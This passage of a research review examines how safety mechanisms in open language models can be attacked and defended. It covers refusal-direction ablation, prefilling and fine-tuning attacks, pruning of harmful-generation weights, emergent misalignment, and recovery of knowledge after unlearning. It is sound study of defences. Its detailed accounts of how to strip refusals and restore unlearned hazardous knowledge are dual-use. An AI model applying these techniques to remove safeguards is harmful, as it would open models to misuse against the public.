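In November 2026, Merchan and colleagues published the most careful test of whether dispersal works. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 566 harmful and 566 harmless prompts with the loss

L = L_response + λ₁L_mean + λ₂L_distill

The first term trains the model on its own original answers. The second is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, averaged over layers, so reducing it should weaken any direction computed as the difference between those averages. The third term, distillation, keeps the model's next-word predictions close to the original's. This matters because a model can also become hard to ablate by refusing everything. One version, trained to match both averages and covariances without distillation, refused 53% of harmless prompts.

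The attack by Merchan and colleagues repeats its search after each ablation and removes up to 20 directions. They counted how many directions it had to remove before the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts fell below 30%. The main version of the attack follows the code of Arditi and colleagues in not searching the last fifth of the layers.

| Test | Untouched model | Trained model |
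|---|---|---|
| Llama, last fifth of layers excluded | 4 | 11 |
| The same directions, prompts from other benchmarks | 1 | 8 |
| Llama, all layers | more than 20 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1 |

With the last layers excluded, the training seems to have worked. Before ablation, the trained model still refused 95% of harmful prompts and only 4% of harmless ones, and its general abilities did not suffer. Distillation alone raised the number of directions to only 5, so most of the gain came from matching the averages.

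The gain disappeared when the attacker could search all the layers. Three directions were then enough for the trained model, and the second and third came from layers that the main attack had skipped. For the untouched model, even 20 directions did not meet the criterion. That result exaggerates the difference between the models, because the untouched model's measured refusal rate first fell below 30% after only two directions. It did not fall steadily from there, and its confidence interval never dropped fully below 30%. An attacker could also use the restricted search on the untouched model and succeed with four directions. If the attacker picks the better search for each model, the untouched model takes four directions and the trained model takes three, which is no evidence of added protection.

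A gradient-based attack gave similar results. With four directions optimized together, the trained model refused 22% of harmful prompts and the untouched one refused 31%. With eight, the rates were 27% and 16%. The Qwen model showed no gain either. Merchan and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts along a single direction. At the best layer, the probes were about 99% accurate in both the untouched and the trained model. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues implies that if the averages had become equal, a linear probe trained in the usual way could do no better than guess. The training therefore changed which directions the attack found without removing the difference that makes such directions possible. Some information about harmfulness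 has to remain for the model to refuse only harmful prompts.

### A higher cost or a moved signal?

The controlled test suggests that dispersal only moves the refusal signal somewhere a particular attack doesn't target. This doesn't easily explain Coalson and Hong's result. Their gradient search ran on the finished model and could have found the signal in a new direction, yet it reached 17% compliance instead of 93%.

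The broadest comparison also gives some support to the view that a defence can raise the attacker's costs. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their own defence, INSEP, reduces the quantity

(difference between the harmful and harmless averages)² ÷ (sum of the two variances)

along the refusal direction, with further loss terms that preserve the model's refusals and its harmless answers. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, ablating the difference of means gave a score of 0.05 in the defended Qwen2.5-7B and 0.80 in the undefended one. An automated search over edits gave 0.17 and 0.85.

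INSEP resembles the method that Merchan and colleagues tested, which lost its advantage in the controlled test when an attacker optimized a direction against the defended model. Brugere and colleagues did not try this attack on INSEP, so their results may be too favourable. Earlier defences had even narrower tests. According to Brugere and colleagues, each one, including extended refusal, had been tested against at most one abliteration-type attack.

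Their comparison also shows that a low harm score can mislead. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to hide the refusal direction behind random substitutes instead of spreading it, and reports that this raised refusal after ablation by 2 points in one model and 15 in another. When Brugere and colleagues tested this defence on Qwen2.5-7B, the model had a harm score of 0.04 under ablation, but only 54% of its answers were coherent. On a combined measure of harm, answer quality and general ability, five of the eight models did worse with ReFAT than with no defence.

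None of the defences helped much against fine-tuning. After 100 steps on harmful examples, every defended version of Llama 3.2 1B scored within 0.07 of the undefended model's 0.73. Against ablation, INSEP had kept that model's worst score to 0.15. Dispersal can therefore make direction-based edits harder, though how much harder depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. Anyone willing to fine-tune an open model can avoid that difficulty.

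### Inspection and repair

A concentrated safeguard is also easier for the developer to monitor and restore. Coalson and Hong tested an attack that scrambles the word order of harmful requests, using a version of Gemma 2 9B with additional refusal training. The attack succeeded 82% of the time and reduced activation along the model's refusal direction by 96%. When they restored that direction while the model was answering, the attack stopped working altogether. Adding a random vector of the same size instead left the success rate at 80%.

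This kind of repair requires knowing which direction to restore. In the Llama 3 8B model that Coalson and Hong trained for ten rounds, the last five directions hardly activated on harmful prompts, and the model kept refusing even when all ten were ablated. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to refuse through nonlinear operations that a search for directions cannot detect. A developer could not easily tell whether such a mechanism still worked after an update, or adjust it if the model started to refuse harmless requests.

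## Does safety training gather harmful generation into a small set of weights?

Removing refusal shows that a model can write harmful answers, but not which weights it uses to write them. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that harmful answers depend on a compact set of weights, mostly separate from the ones behind ordinary abilities. The set was more compact and easier to separate in alignment-trained models, a pattern they call mechanistic compression. If they are right, safety training localizes part of the unwanted capability as well as the safeguard, and a developer could try to remove that part of the capability before release.

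### Scoring each weight

The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers first ablated refusal in each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset. They then estimated how much each weight helps the model produce those answers.

The estimate uses the loss L, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to a text. For a weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. The importance score is

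s = w × ∂L/∂w

Pruning the weight (setting it to zero) changes it by −w and therefore changes the loss by about −s. For example, a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.5 has a score of −0.1, so pruning it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. If the gradient were +0.5, the score would be +0.1 and pruning the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. The method therefore picks the weights with the most negative scores.

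Many of these weights also support harmless answers. To protect them, the researchers computed the same score on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction may be important. They then took the set difference

pruned weights = (top weights for harmful answers) − (top weights for ordinary answers)

Suppose weight A scores −0.10 on the harmful answers and has almost no effect on ordinary ones, while weight B scores −0.12 but ranks near the top for ordinary answers too. The method prunes A and keeps B.

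The final set contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or up to about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The score is a linear approximation computed for one weight at a time, so it cannot predict the effect of setting thousands of weights to zero together. The researchers had to prune the whole set and test the model to measure that effect.

### How much harmful generation disappears?

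They tested the pruned models on 150 harmful requests from a different benchmark, HEx-PHI. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Chat models refuse most such requests, so they also used attacks that get past refusal. Under prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer, pruning reduced the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to nearly zero in Qwen 14B.

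The table gives the scores before and after pruning under five other attacks. A dash means the attack did not work on the unpruned model or the model could not read the encoded request.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in other languages | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Suffix found by optimization | 0.28 → 0.00 | – | – |
| Encoded requests | – | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.11 → 0.03 |
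| Long prompt full of compliant answers | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

Most of the reductions are large, but these attacks were fairly weak to begin with. Pruning also made the models refuse more, so a low score could mean that the safeguard became stronger while the ability to write harmful answers stayed the same.

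A harder test combined prefilling with refusal ablation. Pruning then lowered Llama's harm score only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Under the same combined attack, the best settings cut the harm score by more than 80% in all three models on AdvBench requests, which came from the same collection as those used to find the weights. The two sets of results may use different pruning settings, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, the method seems to capture less of what a model needs to answer harmful requests that differ from the ones used to select the weights.

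Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Pruning a random set of weights, matched in number and size, left both harmful answers and general abilities almost unchanged. Pruning the weights ranked next for harmful answers reduced harm less than pruning the top-ranked ones, and the difference was greater in the Qwen models.

The weights also seem to be shared across kinds of harm. Pruning the weights identified using one category of harmful requests reduced harmful answers in other categories. The sets of weights identified for any two categories overlapped more with each other than with the weights for answering trivia questions.

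These weights are few, but they are spread through much of the model. The researchers looked for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning these weights matched the effect of pruning them in every layer. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of the model. For harmful generation, Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and in both Qwen models even a run of half the layers was not enough. A developer who wants to monitor or remove this capability therefore has to deal with weights scattered across many layers.

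### Producing harm and understanding it

A content moderation model must be able to recognize harmful text, but it doesn't need to be able to write it. To test whether a model can have one ability without the other, Orgad and colleagues asked pruned models whether a request was harmful and why.

The pruned models often refused even these questions. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, Qwen 14B refused 1% of the time before pruning and 99% of the time afterwards. The researchers used prefilling to get past these refusals, with a neutral opening for the yes-or-no question. Another model rated the quality of the explanations on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen 14B. This loss was much smaller than the near-total loss of harmful answers under prefilling.

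The pruned models could also still detect harmful requests, but they made more mistakes. Llama still labelled every harmful request as harmful, but it mislabelled 32% of harmless requests, up from 2%. Qwen 14B caught 90% of the harmful requests, down from 99%, and mislabelled 8% of the harmless ones. Anyone using the pruned Qwen model as a moderator would first have had to get around its refusals.

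Refusal can also be removed while the ability to write harmful answers survives. Pruning weights that support refusal cut Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85% to 6% and Qwen 14B's from 100% to 4%, and both models wrote harmful answers fluently. This is a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for two abilities that can each be damaged while the other survives. It supports the view that refusal keeps a model from using its ability to write harmful answers but does not change that ability.

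Detecting and explaining harm were harder to separate. Pruning refusal also made the explanations worse. After refusal was pruned with an older, much more aggressive method, Qwen 14B objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" was ambiguous. In Llama, the researchers found no way to prune detection without also destroying trivia accuracy and coherent writing. In Qwen 14B, pruning the weights for explanation raised the harm score under prefilling from 0.17 to 0.51, so some of those weights probably help the model refuse.

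The top-ranked weights for the different abilities hardly overlapped. For any two sets, the weights in both made up less than 3.3% of the weights in either. But the side effects show that abilities can depend on each other even when their top-ranked weights are nearly separate.

### Costs, and a comparison with factual knowledge

Pruning lowered accuracy on trivia questions (TriviaQA) by about 4 points in both Llama and Qwen 14B. Average scores on other language tests fell by 4 to 5 points. The models also followed instructions less well.

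The damage was greater on harmless questions close to subjects that the models had learned to refuse. The researchers wrote a set of legitimate questions about financial advice, since models often refuse financial requests involving fraud or insider trading. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on the legitimate questions from 2% to 70% and reduced the share it answered fully from 86% to 12%. The Qwen models still answered about 90%, but Qwen 14B began 73% of its responses with an apology, which it had never done before pruning. Standard benchmarks alone would miss most of these changes.

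To test whether any ability would look separable under this method, the researchers scored weights on 1,000 trivia questions and pruned the ones that supported correct answers. In all three models, harmful generation declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. Pruning for harm, by contrast, could remove most harmful answers with only a small loss of accuracy. The researchers conclude that factual knowledge is not separable in the way harmful generation is.

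The comparison is uneven because a detailed harmful answer usually needs facts, whereas a trivia answer doesn't need harmful generation. Removing facts would damage harmful answers even if the two abilities used quite different weights. The control does show that pruning cannot isolate every ability. A fairer comparison would use another narrow behaviour that also draws on general knowledge, such as writing recipes or legal letters. The researchers acknowledge that other capabilities may be just as easy to prune.

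### Does alignment training cause the compression?

To measure compression, Orgad and colleagues pruned each model by different amounts and recorded how much the harm score fell for a given loss of trivia accuracy. The table gives the largest reduction in the harm score with a loss of at most 5 points of accuracy. For the last column, they combined the prefilling attack with refusal ablation, so that stronger refusal cannot explain the result. They ran this combined test only on chat models.

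| Model | Prefilling | Prefilling and refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 48% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 92% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, pretrained | 94% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, pretrained | 93% | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat | 94% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 18% | – |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 66% | 12% |
| OLMo 3 7B, first stage of pretraining | 37% | – |
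| OLMo 3 7B, second stage of pretraining | 46% | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, training on long texts | 70% | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B, preference optimization | 98% | 83% |
| OLMo 3 7B, reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

Llama fits the hypothesis well. Mistral's chat model was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and its separability mostly disappears once refusal is ablated. So instruction tuning alone does not seem to be enough to produce separability.

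The Qwen models fit less well because their pretrained versions are already almost as separable as their chat versions. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining text contained examples of refusals, because before pruning the two pretrained models refused or added warnings in 48% and 40% of their answers. But OLMo did so in 45% of its answers after the second stage of pretraining, and its separability was only 46%. These rates therefore don't establish the explanation, though it may still be right. The models differ more in how they react to pruning, which made the pretrained Qwen models refuse more and OLMo refuse less.

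OLMo is the most informative case because its developers published a checkpoint from every stage. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, most of the separability came from refusal, and allowing a 10-point loss of accuracy did not improve on the 39% reduction. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to make the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. After DPO, pruning with the same 10-point allowance cut the harm score under the combined attack by 94%, and after reinforcement learning it cut the score by 96%. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training first builds a refusal gate and then reorganizes the machinery behind it.

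The sequence shows when the change appeared, but is much weaker evidence of what caused the change, because the stages differ in far more than their safety content. Orgad and colleagues describe DPO as training the model to prefer aligned answers over misaligned ones, but OLMo's preference data had a broader purpose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data contained 125,000 pairs that set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, another 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

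Safety examples were probably a small share of these pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, presents preference tuning as a way to improve capabilities. About 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts in the reasoning version's preference data came from safety datasets. For the ordinary chat version, which Orgad and colleagues studied, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that one safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplied 10,957 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 2,203 for DPO. The deeper change thus appeared at the stage with fewer CoCoNot examples.

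DPO changed other dispositions as well. Blank and colleagues found that the share of correct answers the model dropped when the user objected rose from 12% to 32% during this stage, although the preference data contained no explicit examples of this. When they trained on the pairs that contrasted a strong and a weak model, but reversed the labels to prefer the weak model's answers, the rate was only 0.6%. Preference training can evidently pass on a trait of the model that wrote the preferred answers even when no single answer displays it. That model was Qwen3-32B, and its handling of harmful requests might have spread in the same way, though Blank and colleagues did not test this.

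More compression did not make the model safer on ordinary prompts either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of prompts on one benchmark and 4.8% on another. DPO raised the unsafe rate, and the final chat model's rates were 3.9% and 9.8%. Orgad and colleagues did find that the DPO version resisted prefilling better, with a harm score of 0.28, compared with 0.59 before DPO. But separability measures what a developer could remove by pruning, which may be largely unrelated to how often a model gives unsafe answers.

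The researchers also scored the weights of pretrained and chat models on different texts, which weakens the comparison and may account for some of the apparent compression. Pretrained models do not reliably answer instructions, so the researchers had them continue from the first ten tokens of the chat models' answers. Separability also varied with size among the Qwen2.5 chat models. Harmful generation was inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable at 7 billion only with a significant loss of ability, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

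A cleaner experiment would run preference training twice from the same fine-tuned checkpoint for the same number of steps, once with safety pairs and once with harmless pairs. If only the run with safety pairs produced compression beyond refusal, safety training would be the likely cause. Orgad and colleagues accept that a more controlled study is needed.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) seems to point the other way. It compares the main directions in which a model's weights move during alignment, during fine-tuning on harmful data and during fine-tuning on mathematics. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, but the harmful and mathematical updates overlapped more. This suggests that training uses a general learning subspace for any task.

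Both findings can be true. Large weight changes show where training altered the model, but most of that change may have nothing to do with safety. Pruning tests which individual weights a finished model needs for a behaviour. A few scattered weights could be critical for harmful answers even if every kind of fine-tuning moves the matrices in similar directions. But a developer should not expect to find one block of weights devoted to safety.

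### What fine-tuning brings back

Pruning leaves the knowledge behind harmful answers in the model, and a little training can give the model another way to use it. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, much of the harmful generation returned.

The recovery was incomplete. A judge model rated answers produced after the same fine-tuning, with prefilling, on a scale of 1 to 10 for how useful they would be to someone with bad intentions. Answers from the unpruned models had a median score of 9. Answers from the pruned models scored lower, and more of them fell between 1 and 4. Some had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no workable detail. StrongREJECT often gave these nearly the same score as answers that were actually harmful, so it overstated the recovery.

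However, thirty examples is very few, and a determined attacker could use thousands. The experiment also did not compare the effort of relearning the capability with the effort of teaching it to a model that never had it. The lower scores after 30 examples could mean that pruning caused lasting damage, or only that the attacker needed a little more data.

Ordinary customization can also weaken the protection. The researchers fine-tuned the models on a harmless general instruction dataset. As the first table shows, the pruned Llama stayed at 0.04, while the pruned Qwen 32B rose to 0.15, about two thirds of the untouched model's score after the same training. Qwen 32B kept the least protection, even though harmful generation should be among the easiest to separate in that model. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

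The weights are better understood as a necessary but not sufficient part of the mechanism the model currently uses to produce harmful answers. Those answers also depend on facts and language skills stored elsewhere, which fine-tuning can reconnect. Pruning the weights therefore suppresses harmful answers by disabling part of that mechanism, without adding a new safeguard. This gives no protection against someone who can fine-tune the model, but it could make prompt-based attacks on a hosted model much less effective.

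### Does compression make harm spread?

Compression might also contribute to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained on risky financial advice may suggest illegal street racing to a bored user. If all harmful behaviour depends on the same few weights, training that strengthens them in one area could make the model more harmful in every area.

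Orgad and colleagues first made this argument. In two earlier abstracts of their work, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, they state that compression explains emergent misalignment. They support this by reporting that pruning harm-generation weights "in a narrow domain" substantially reduces emergent misalignment. The pruned weights came from the narrow training data, such as bad medical advice. They were not the weights that support compliance with harmful requests, although the abstracts describe both sets as parts of one mechanism.

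A later version of the paper compares the two sets directly. The researchers used three datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. From each, they set aside 1,000 examples to find weights and used the other 5,000 for fine-tuning. They pruned the models, fine-tuned them and asked them eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data.

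Pruning the weights found from the bad advice reduced emergent misalignment for every model and dataset, and pruning weights found from one kind of advice often reduced the effect of training on another. Pruning the harmful-response weights helped only occasionally and much less. Pruning random weights did not help. The paper now treats compliance with harmful requests and emergent misalignment as distinct problems, and it no longer offers compression as the explanation.

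The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice just as well as the unpruned ones did, even on the examples used to choose the weights to prune. So pruning limited how far the bad behaviour spread rather than simply preventing learning. The side effects were usually small, though Qwen 14B became significantly worse at coding when the researchers pruned the weights found from the extreme-sports data.

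This removes the main evidence that safety training makes misalignment spread more easily by compressing harmful generation into fewer weights. Alignment training made the harmful-response weights more separable, but pruning them does not reliably stop misalignment from spreading. A weaker version of the concern remains, because emergent misalignment does depend on a sparse set of weights that different kinds of bad advice share. But the researchers traced the effect of alignment training only for harmful responses, so there is no evidence that it created or compressed this second set.

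A mechanism can also be shared without being compact. Two kinds of bad advice could rely on the same mechanism whether it used a hundred thousand weights or a billion, and training a model on one kind would affect the other in either case. To test whether compactness itself makes harm spread, researchers would have to give the same narrow training to otherwise similar models that differ in how compact the mechanism is, then compare how widely each model misbehaves.

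## Does unlearning erase knowledge or hide it?

Pruning the weights behind harmful answers leaves the model with most of the facts those answers draw on. Unlearning methods try to remove the facts themselves. A developer fine-tunes a trained model until it does badly on a forget set, which contains text on the unwanted subject, and about as well as before on a retain set, which contains text the model should still know. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would be more reliable, but it is far too expensive for a large model. Since 2024, several groups have tested the cheaper methods and mostly found that they suppress facts learned in pretraining rather than erase them.

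### Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and RMU

Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the training text. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. A variant called gradient difference also keeps it low on the retain set, by minimizing

L = −L_forget + αL_retain

where α sets how much the retain set counts. The forget term has no lower limit, because p can always move closer to zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, and it can end up damaging everything else.

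Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave the same text, and minimizes

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β), with r = p/p₀

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating shows that each update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r = 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods agree. With β = 1, once p has dropped to a hundredth of p₀ the multiplier is about 0.02, and training on that text has nearly stopped.

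Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions meant to indicate dangerous knowledge, with 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. RMU picks a random unit vector u and a layer, and minimizes

‖h − cu‖² on the forget set + α‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set

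Here h is the activation at that layer in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in the original model, and c is a large constant. When a prompt involves the unlearned subject, later layers receive a large, meaningless signal. The model then guesses on multiple-choice questions and writes gibberish if asked to explain.

### Why RMU may leave knowledge in place

If RMU's training reached its target exactly, every token of forget-set text would have the same activation, cu, and nothing else could pass through that layer. But RMU changes the weights of only a few layers, so facts stored in other layers stay where they were. The training may also fall short of its target and add a large component along u without wiping out the original activation. In that case the activation is roughly h₀ + cu, and ablating u gives

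(h₀ + cu) − [(h₀ + cu) · u]u = h₀ − (h₀ · u)u

When an attacker ablates u, the constant c cancels, however large it was. This leaves the original activation minus its own component along u. That component is tiny because u is random, so the attacker loses almost nothing of value. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that in d dimensions, the chance that the cosine between a random vector and a given direction exceeds ε in size is at most 2exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2). For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that bound is about three in a billion.

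In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), Arditi and Chughtai describe RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk". When they ablated one direction, the model regained most of its coherence on hazardous subjects and a significant part of its knowledge, but not all of it. They concluded that RMU also had a deeper effect, which the ablation did not reverse.

Dang and colleagues tested whether the vector has to be random. In an additive version of the method, whose target is h₀ + cu, they replaced the random vector u with directions for particular concepts. With a truthfulness direction, Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, close to the 25.6% reached with a random vector. Its accuracy on single-answer TruthfulQA questions rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, compared with 38.4% for the random vector. With a direction running from negative to positive sentiment, the share of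 negative film reviews that the model labelled positive rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 17% for a random vector.

These tests had nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity. A developer who thinks of unlearning as removal might not check for such side effects, and someone could introduce them on purpose. Dang and colleagues consider the method both a hidden risk and a possible tool. They also tried training the model to ablate the vector on forget-set text, but with a random vector this barely worked, lowering WMDP accuracy only to 50.2%. The calculation above predicts this, since ablating a random direction removes little information.

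### Recovering facts the retraining never mentions

Deeb and Roger tested whether retraining Llama 3 8B on some unlearned facts brings back others. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and fine-tuning on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events and answers to MMLU and WMDP questions, with overlapping WMDP questions removed. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning, but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

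For all three methods, the recovery rate was above 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. On the dates, retraining still recovered much of the unlearned information even when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

The result was different for recently learned facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people, then tried to make it forget them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate below 35% is about what one would expect if none of that knowledge remained.

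They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but the finding matters because much other research uses TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictitious authors that models also learn by fine-tuning. Success on TOFU may be weak evidence that a method can remove what a model learned in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger checked whether their test would miss facts that a model hides separately. They trained the birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be present. Unlearning reduced accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. They acknowledge that this artificial case may not represent how models hide facts in practice.

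### Attacks borrowed from refusal research

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether techniques that defeat refusal also defeat unlearning. They compared a public RMU version of Zephyr 7B with two versions they trained, one with NPO, and one with DPO to refuse questions about hazardous subjects. The table gives each model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP. The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing gives 25%. The models had to choose an option, so a refusal could not lower the score.

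| Intervention | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Ablating one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
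| Pruning a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Łucki and colleagues chose which directions to ablate by taking the difference between the mean outputs of the original and unlearned models at each layer. When they ablated a single direction throughout the RMU model, as Arditi and Chughtai had done, accuracy was 54.2%. When they used a different direction at each layer, accuracy returned to its original level. At least on this measure, then, the deeper effect that Arditi and Chughtai had inferred came mostly from using one direction for every layer.

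Łucki and colleagues raised accuracy by at least 10 points by pruning 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Removing weights cannot add facts, so the pruned weights must have been a localized suppressor of knowledge stored elsewhere.

The optimized prefix is text found by a search and placed before the question. The researchers fitted it to six questions and it raised accuracy across the whole benchmark, so the prefix could not have supplied the answers. However, recovered accuracy on multiple-choice questions overstates what an attacker gains. With such prefixes, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

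Knowledge targeted by RMU was the hardest to read from intermediate layers, but RMU was the easiest method to reverse by other means. A developer who relied on reading those layers would have chosen the weakest of the three methods. NPO resisted reversal best, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deep unlearning in it. But NPO lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully reversed all three methods.

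The same attacks work on unlearned models, but these models are usually not just refusing. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a clean refusal direction in only one of six models that had unlearned the WMDP biology material. Ablating that direction in that model, a variant of RMU, reduced its refusal rate from 98% to 0%. A developer who checks only for a refusal direction could miss the mechanism that hides the knowledge.

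### Relearning from harmless text

Retraining on data from outside the forget set can also bring back unlearned knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained Llama 2 7B on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn that material, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Afterwards, it answered "Hermione Granger". This kind of retraining recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

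They also tested knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They had a GPT model write background paragraphs based on public articles and checked that none directly answered a test question. They gave Zephyr 7B 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a judge model rated its replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lowered the average to 1.67, 1.09 and 1.00, respectively, and fine-tuning the unlearned models on the background text raised it to 5.20, 5.20 and 5.08.

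These ratings probably exaggerate how much knowledge returned. The judge scored relevance and quality, and the unlearned models often wrote broken text, so any training that restored fluent writing would have raised the ratings. In models unlearned with RMU, Hu and colleagues could bring back multiple-choice answers but not written ones.

They attribute relearning to links between words that unlearning can leave intact. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of each word given the words before it, but do not necessarily break the link between two particular words. If the model stops producing the first word, it never reaches the second, and the link between them remains. Training that brings back the first word can then bring back the second.

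To test whether unlearning erases knowledge or hides it, Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then had it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and did not include "Mark". The pair returned in all the test outputs when it had occurred seven times in the original data, in 97% when it had occurred five times, in 23% when it had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once.

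The form of the text also mattered. English lists ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, but Japanese text ending in the same name did so only 9% of the time, no more often than gibberish did. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure drives this kind of recovery more than a shared topic does. If so, screening fine-tuning data by topic would miss some of the texts that undo unlearning.

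### Neurons that suppress an answer

After unlearning, a model may fail to give an answer because the knowledge is gone or because other neurons suppress it. Suppose the neurons that support an answer contribute a total of +5 in the original model. Erasing the knowledge would bring that contribution close to zero. Unlearning could instead leave the +5 in place and develop other neurons that contribute −5. Neither model would give the answer, but training that disturbs the suppressing neurons would bring it back in the second model.

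Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this difference by estimating each neuron's contribution to the forgotten answer as

A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. They tested five methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, on facts about celebrities. In most of the resulting models, the growth in negative contributions was much greater than the fall in positive ones. They call the neurons responsible spurious unlearning neurons.

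The estimate treats the model as linear, so it is only suggestive on its own. Yang and colleagues strengthened the case by adding a penalty to gradient difference that discourages negative contributions from growing. They then retrained each model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy recovered to 48% with ordinary gradient difference and 15% with the penalty. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures were 28% and 5%.

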